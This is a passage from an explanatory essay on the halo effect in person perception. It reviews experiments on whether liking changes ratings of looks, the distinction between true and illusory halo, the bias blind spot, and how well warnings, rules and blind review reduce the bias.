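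The second experiment was preregistered and had 457 participants aged 19 to 75. Honesty again increased attractiveness, with F = 78.65. When a test compares two groups, F is the square of t, so t is about 8.9 and the conversion used for the 1977 results gives

d = 2 × 8.9 / √457 ≈ 0.83.

The corresponding figure for the Belgian instructor's appearance was 0.87. The two figures may be similar partly by coincidence, since a story about theft and a cold interview are very different manipulations. But this experiment supports an effect of liking on ratings of looks without the main doubt about the tapes, because the person in a still photograph can't smile more in one condition than in the other.

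Niimi and Goto varied honesty rather than liking, though participants did find the honest person more likable. Describing someone as creative, unlike describing them as honest, made no difference to ratings of the face. The researchers also found no evidence that the stories affected ratings by putting participants in a good or bad mood.

It is less clear whether such information changes what people see or only how they feel about it. In the first experiment, participants rated 20 physical characteristics, and honesty affected only ratings of attractiveness and how kind the face looked. Ratings of more descriptive features, such as the roundness of the eyes, didn't change significantly. Earlier researchers had found broader effects. Hassin and Trope's participants, for example, rated kind people as having shorter ears and rounder chins. *She just doesn't look like a philosopher. . .?* (Forgas,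 2011) cites a 1968 experiment by Wilson in which students judged a guest lecturer to be taller when he was introduced as a high-status academic. This suggests that judgments of even a measurable attribute can be affected, though in this case by status rather than liking.

People who know each other may show a similar effect. According to He's *What is good is beautiful (and what isn't, isn't)* (2022), Kniffin and Wilson compared ratings of faces by strangers with ratings by classmates and other acquaintances and found that nonphysical traits affected the acquaintances' judgments of looks. Rating acquaintances is closer to ordinary life than rating a photograph with a story attached. But the raters were not randomly assigned to know the people they rated, so they might have got to know classmates whose looks already appealed to them.

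In Landy and Sigall's experiment, men graded an essay accompanied by a photograph that showed its supposed author as either an attractive or an unattractive woman. The men gave the attractive woman's essay higher grades, as Hill (1974) also reported. Nisbett and Wilson described the effect as very pronounced, especially when the essay was poor. The men could read the whole essay, so they didn't need to guess its quality from the photograph. Still, grading an essay requires more interpretation than looking at a face, and a grader may give a weak argument the benefit of the doubt.

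Forgas used a similar method to test whether mood changes the halo effect. He asked 246 students to spend about ten minutes writing about a happy event, a sad event or the area where they lived. They then read a one-page philosophical essay by "Robin Taylor," with a photograph of either a middle-aged man with a beard and spectacles or a young woman with frizzy hair and a T-shirt. Students in a neutral mood rated the essay higher when they thought the man had written it (d = 0.39). The difference was larger among those in a good mood (d = 0.61) and not significant among those in a bad mood. Ratings of the writer's competence followed the same pattern.

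Forgas's explanation was that sad people pay closer attention to what is in front of them, while happy people rely more on general impressions. In a separate group of 40 students, the sad ones read for an average of 87 seconds and the happy ones for 70, which fits this explanation. Forgas concluded that bad mood had eliminated the halo effect. The effect did depend on mood, but each mood group had only 82 students, divided between two photographs, so a small effect could have remained among the sad students.

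A larger problem with treating this as a test of liking is that when Forgas checked the photographs beforehand with 48 other students, they found the man and the woman equally likable but thought the man looked much more like a philosopher. Forgas distinguished halo effects, which come from an individual's own characteristics, from stereotypes about groups, but an experiment with one older man and one young woman can't separate the two. It is better evidence about how mood affects the use of irrelevant information than about the effect Nisbett and Wilson studied.

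### True and illusory halo

Many other claims about halo effects rest on correlations between ratings. In *Evidence of Halo Effects in Student Evaluations of Communication Instruction*, 128 students rated one professor on five measures, including teaching effectiveness, vocal clarity and physical attractiveness. The correlations ranged from .28 to .72, and the article treats them as a sign of halo. It classes vocal clarity as irrelevant to teaching effectiveness, although students are unlikely to learn much from a lecturer they can't hear clearly.

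Psychologists call a real association between attributes "true halo" and the extra association that judges add "illusory halo." The 128 students all rated the same professor, so real differences between professors can't explain the correlations among their ratings. But differences in the students' tastes could, and so could a tendency of some students to give high marks for everything.

A simple model shows how an experiment can avoid this problem. Suppose that a student's rating R of an attribute is

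R = A + hG + e,

where A is how the attribute would strike the student apart from any liking, G is the student's global evaluation, h is the strength of the halo effect and e is random error. Differences in taste affect A, so they can make two ratings correlated even when h is zero.

Random assignment to a warm or cold tape escapes much of this difficulty. Chance decides which tape each student sees, so students' tastes should be about the same in the two groups. If the instructor's features are also the same on both tapes, the average A is equal and cancels out:

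average R (warm) − average R (cold) = h × [average G (warm) − average G (cold)].

The left side can be nonzero only if h is nonzero. With the standardized differences from 1977, h for appearance is 0.87 divided by 1.6, or about 0.5, so an increase of one standard deviation in liking raised ratings of the instructor's looks by about half a standard deviation. This estimate is too high if his smile differed between the tapes.

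Researchers without such an experiment have tried to compare the correlations in judges' ratings with the true ones. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), participants rated sets of videotapes whose true correlations varied widely. Only extreme differences in the true correlations produced reliable differences in the ratings, and judges overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. The size of a correlation between ratings is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the judges added.

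By 1993 Murphy and colleagues had concluded that the traditional view of halo was wrong or doubtful in all its main parts. According to *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, that view held that halo was common, was a judge's error with true and illusory components, inflated correlations and did harm. Murphy and colleagues proposed a moratorium on using halo indices, such as the average correlation among ratings, as outcomes in applied research. A company that trained its managers until these correlations fell couldn't know whether the managers had become more accurate or had stopped reporting a real association. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* makes a similar point about interviews, where an overall impression can be a valid preview of more specific qualities and removing its influence can make ratings worse.

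Ratings can also contain some halo and still be useful. In the University of Bristol's *How reliable are Student Evaluations of Teaching?*, Edmund Cannon and Giam Pietro Cipriani compared students' answers about teaching with independent information, including the capacity of lecture rooms. They reported that the answers correlated highly with this information, despite a possible halo effect. A critic who reanalyzed their results found more halo and less accuracy, and Cannon (2023) defended the original test. They disagree about how well ratings reflect the facts, whereas the tape experiment tested whether liking can change ratings when the facts stay the same.

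### Little new evidence on the denial

The 1977 experiment was unusual because Nisbett and Wilson asked students what had influenced their ratings. Most of the other researchers did not, including Kelley and, in their two experiments on honesty, Niimi and Goto. Nisbett and Wilson argued that Landy and Sigall's result was also evidence of unawareness, because the men would have been horrified to learn that they had marked an essay up or down for its author's looks. That guess is plausible, but some of the men may have known and not cared.

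Forgas questioned his participants afterwards and reported that they showed no awareness of the manipulations. But a student who failed to guess that the experiment was about a photograph could still readily admit that the photograph had influenced them. The evidence that people deny the effect of liking on their ratings of someone's looks, mannerisms and accent still comes mainly from the 34 students whom Nisbett and Wilson asked.

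## Whether knowing about the bias lets people correct it

Nisbett and Wilson thought the halo effect could work only on people who didn't notice it. They wrote that people who could judge attributes independently "would surely do so," and that the altered judgments seemed to "require the absence of awareness." If they were right, students who knew about the halo effect would correct for it, and it would disappear.

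Forewarning means telling judges about a bias before they judge. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) tested it in *The halo effect revisited: Forewarned is not forearmed*. People who had heard about the halo effect still showed it, contrary to Wilson's prediction. Some later accounts wrongly credit this experiment to Nisbett and Wilson.

In a 1986 study of 61 people, by contrast, teaching participants about the halo effect eliminated it. A lesson may help people more than a warning does, but 61 people is a small sample for showing that an effect has gone. If half of the participants had the lesson, and half of those rated a likable person and the rest an unlikable one, each average would come from about 15 people. In groups that small, a halo effect as large as the 1977 one for appearance would fail to reach significance more than a third of the time, and an effect half that size would fail about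 four times in five.

The 1981 result doesn't quite refute the original prediction. Participants were warned that liking often changes ratings, but a warning doesn't let people notice their liking for this particular man changing how his face looks to them. If awareness means noticing the influence as it happens, the forewarned participants may have been as unaware as the students in 1977. But this defense makes the prediction very hard to test, since nobody knows how to give people that kind of awareness.

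### What a successful correction requires

In 1994 Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to correct a biased judgment, a person must notice the influence, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgment accordingly. A warning helps mainly with noticing, so it can easily fail.

Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, illustrated the difficulty of correcting a suspected bias with a law partner, Ms. Green, who interviews a young African-American lawyer. She finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him, then wonders whether his race influenced her. She has no way of knowing what she would have thought of a white candidate who gave the same answers.

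Wilson and Brekke also surveyed earlier attempts to reduce biases by warning people about them. In some studies awareness eliminated the bias, but in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. The disagreement between the 1981 and 1986 studies is therefore not unusual.

Several experimenters have produced overcorrection. People who have recently been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realize that something arbitrary made them think about it, they often rate the stranger as less kind than if they had never thought about it. According to Econlib, economists might take a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as a sign of rationality, presumably because the errors could cancel out on average, though that wouldn't help a job applicant who was rated too low.

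The size of the bias matters when people try to correct it. Suppose a student would rate an instructor's accent 5 on an 8-point scale, where 8 is the most appealing, if she had no feelings about him. She dislikes him, which lowers her rating to 4, and she then tries to correct her rating.

| Points she adds | Final accent rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | The bias remains |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | She undercorrects, and the rating is half a point too low |
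| 1 | 5 | She removes the bias |
| 2 | 6 | She overcorrects, and the rating is a point too high |

If the bias lowers a rating by b points and the judge adds c points to correct it, the remaining error is c − b. The correction improves the rating only if c is greater than 0 and less than 2b. This student's dislike lowered her rating by 1 point, so adding 2 points would leave it as far off as making no correction. If her dislike had lowered it by only 0.3 points, even a 1-point correction would have made it less accurate.

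The correction also has to go in the right direction. Students who like an instructor have to lower their ratings of his attributes, while students who dislike him have to raise them. If a warning only lowered everyone's ratings by the same amount, the difference between the groups, which is the halo effect, would not change.

The student could also adjust the wrong rating. Suppose she believes that the instructor's accent caused her dislike, as many of the students who saw the cold tape apparently did. She decides not to hold the accent against him and raises her liking rating from 3 to 4. Her accent rating is still a point too low. If the accent played no part in her dislike, her liking rating was accurate before and is now a point too high.

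### Looking inward and finding no bias

Someone who knows how to correct a bias must also think a correction is needed. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself, makes that less likely. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including the halo effect, and asked how strongly they themselves and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

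Stanford students might have had some reason to think that they reasoned better than the average American. In a second survey, 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The difference shrank, to 5.05 for themselves against 5.85 for their classmates, but it was still significant, both overall and for the halo effect alone. The students didn't claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are hard to overlook in oneself, so the wish to look good can't fully explain the blind spot.

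The students rated themselves slightly above the midpoint of the scale, labeled "somewhat," so they didn't think they were free of bias. It may be easier to admit to a bias in general than to accept that it has just affected a particular judgment. Pronin and colleagues tested this in another study by having 91 students compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness. Of the 91, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70% to 80% of people do this, and said how they thought objective measures would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said the measures would be less flattering, while 63% said their own ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of them surely were better than average, but probably not that many.

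The third study asked people to judge themselves and someone else at the same time. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. One student in each pair, chosen at random, received a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs then read about the tendency to prefer tests on which one does well. On a 7-point scale, they rated its influence on their partners (4.30) higher than its influence on themselves (3.57).

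Most of this difference came from the successful students, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The unsuccessful students gave 3.60 and 3.40, which is not a significant difference. People may suspect bias more readily in someone who complains about a test after failing it than in someone who praises a test after passing it. The result is weaker evidence of a general blind spot than the overall averages suggest.

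Emily Pronin later argued that the blind spot comes largely from how people check themselves for bias. In her chapter *The Introspection Illusion*, in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009), she proposed that people judge their own bias by examining their thoughts and motives, but judge other people's by their behavior. A student who remembers no unfair thought about the Belgian instructor would therefore conclude that the ratings were fair. Experiments in Pronin and Kugler's *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) support part of this account, since participants gave more weight to introspection than to behavior when assessing bias in themselves, but not in others.

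If this is right, asking judges to examine their consciences may only make them more confident. Teaching them about the limits of introspection could work better. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes on Pronin's chapter, students in one of Pronin and Kugler's experiments read an article about how often people are unaware of what influences them, and afterwards showed no bias blind spot, meaning that they rated themselves as no less biased than other people. But someone can accept that they are as biased as others and still make judgments that are just as biased as before.

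Psychologists still disagree about how much of the blind spot introspection explains. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin also pointed to people's wish to think well of themselves and their conviction that they see things as they are. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, a more recent article, describes the cause as still unclear.

### Changing how people judge

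If people can't detect the halo effect in themselves, it may be easier to change how they make ratings. For example, judges can rate everyone on one attribute before moving to the next, which separates their ratings of each person. In *Experimental Manipulation of the Halo Effect*, Johnson and Vidulich (1956) had 18 participants rate one well-known person a day on five traits, while another 18 rated all five people on a single trait each day. They concluded that halo comes partly from judgment and not only from real associations between traits.

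Both groups rated the same five people, so real associations between the traits can't explain a difference between the groups. But the groups were small, and a weaker correlation doesn't prove that the ratings are more accurate. The method also can't remove opinions judges already hold, and people tend to have opinions about anyone famous.

Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, on favoritism toward good-looking people. In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, they invited researchers to submit methods for reducing this bias and tested 30 of the methods on more than 20,000 participants in four rounds. Participants decided which of 64 applicants to admit to an imaginary honor society. They saw each applicant's photograph, two grade averages, an interview score and a rating of the recommendation letters. Half the applicants were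 slightly better qualified than the others. Participants given no special instructions made the right decision about two-thirds of the time, and they set a lower standard for attractive applicants.

A method could help by making participants better at telling stronger applicants from weaker ones, or by reducing the difference between the standards they set for attractive and unattractive applicants. The methods had to take less than seven minutes, couldn't change the task and couldn't explicitly mention attractiveness, because the organizers wanted techniques that would work against other biases too. Nine methods helped in the first round, and three of them kept helping in later rounds without making participants less accurate. A fourth, Trial-and-Error Feedback, narrowly missed significance in the first round but helped in the later ones. The table gives the combined effects of these four,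 as standardized differences (d), in the three rounds that dealt with attractiveness alone.

| Method | What participants did | Improvement in telling applicants apart | Reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Out-of-Three Rule | Accepted applicants who met at least two of three given cutoffs | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| Criteria Reinforcement Exercise | Accepted applicants who were above the given averages overall | 1.04 | 0.23 |
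| Trial-and-Error Feedback | Practiced on 32 other applicants and learned which decisions were right | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Criteria from Mean Values | Estimated the average qualifications and wrote their own rule | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.16 |

The two most effective methods gave people a simple rule. With the Two-Out-of-Three Rule, accuracy in the second round rose from 68% to 80%. In another round, participants also favored applicants from their own political party, and both methods reduced that bias too. Participants who said they had hiring experience were also biased, and the same two methods helped them.

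Two other methods led participants to treat attractive and unattractive applicants more equally, but also to make more mistakes about both in the second round. One method gave participants a complicated rule, and the other had them choose a single qualification to judge by.

The contest tested the influence of looks on admissions decisions, whereas the 1977 experiment tested the influence of liking on ratings of looks and other attributes. This difference limits what can be learned from the contest about correcting the halo effect. A rule could lead people to the right answer in the contest because its organizers had decided in advance which applicants were better qualified, but there is no formula for how appealing a Belgian accent is.

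Seven of the 30 methods made people aware of bias in general, and none of those seven reliably reduced it. One was to explain the bias blind spot to participants and encourage them to examine their decisions as an outside observer would. Another, which came close to breaking the rule about attractiveness, was to show participants pictures of a more attractive and a less attractive group and tell them that people judge the first group to be more competent because of its members' faces.

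These methods may still have had a small effect. In the first round, bias was 0.09 to 0.11 standard deviations lower with five of the seven methods than in the control group, which received no special instructions. None of these differences was significant, and the five results aren't independent, because Roy and colleagues compared every method with the same control group. If that group happened to be unusually biased, all the methods would have looked slightly better than they were.

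A warning that names the bias appears to work a little better. In *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2019), Axt, Casola and Nosek ran seven preregistered studies with more than 7,000 participants. Participants chose among honor society applicants who differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking participants to avoid bias based on one of these factors reduced that bias slightly (r = .095, or a d of about 0.19) but had almost no effect on the other. People told which bias to avoid know what to look for and often which way to adjust, but not how much, which may be one reason the improvement was so small.

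### Blind review and honest judges

Nisbett and Wilson ended their article with advice for people who write rules on blind review, conflicts of interest and nepotism. Such rules are partly meant to stop corrupt people, but Nisbett and Wilson advised treating assurances of independent judgment as suspect even from "the most virtuous and disinterested participants."

The contest gives some support to this advice. In each round, 83% to 85% of the participants who received no special instructions believed they hadn't used attractiveness in their decisions, yet as a group they favored attractive applicants. The bias was fairly small (d = 0.24 in the first round and 0.29 in the second), so many of them may have been right about themselves. But someone in charge of admissions couldn't have used their assurances to tell the biased judges from the unbiased ones.

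In one of the seven awareness methods, participants read about orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the judges can't see the musicians. They were then invited to cover each applicant's photograph with a hand. Anyone who did this for every applicant could not have favored the attractive ones, yet the 440 people who received the invitation were just as biased as those who hadn't. Roy and colleagues inferred that participants had ignored the suggestion because they were confident of being objective. The researchers didn't check how many people covered the photographs, but the bias would very likely have fallen if most had.

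This experiment tested the effect of inviting judges to use a screen, not the effect of the screen itself. It suggests that an organization that wants blind judgments should remove the photographs or names itself, since judges who believe they are fair may see no reason to avoid looking at them. Similar reasoning applies to conflicts of interest, but there the information can't be removed, because judges already know their own interests. If their assurances of fairness are unreliable, it is safer to have someone else decide.

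Blinding has limits even when it is compulsory. An examiner can't grade an oral examination without hearing the student's accent and manner. Even when an essay is anonymous, an examiner who dislikes the first page may be too hard on the rest. Hiding identities can also remove useful information. As Roy and colleagues pointed out, a glowing reference means less from a supervisor who praises every trainee than from one who rarely praises anyone. A committee that hides referees' names to avoid favoritism can't tell which kind of supervisor wrote a reference.
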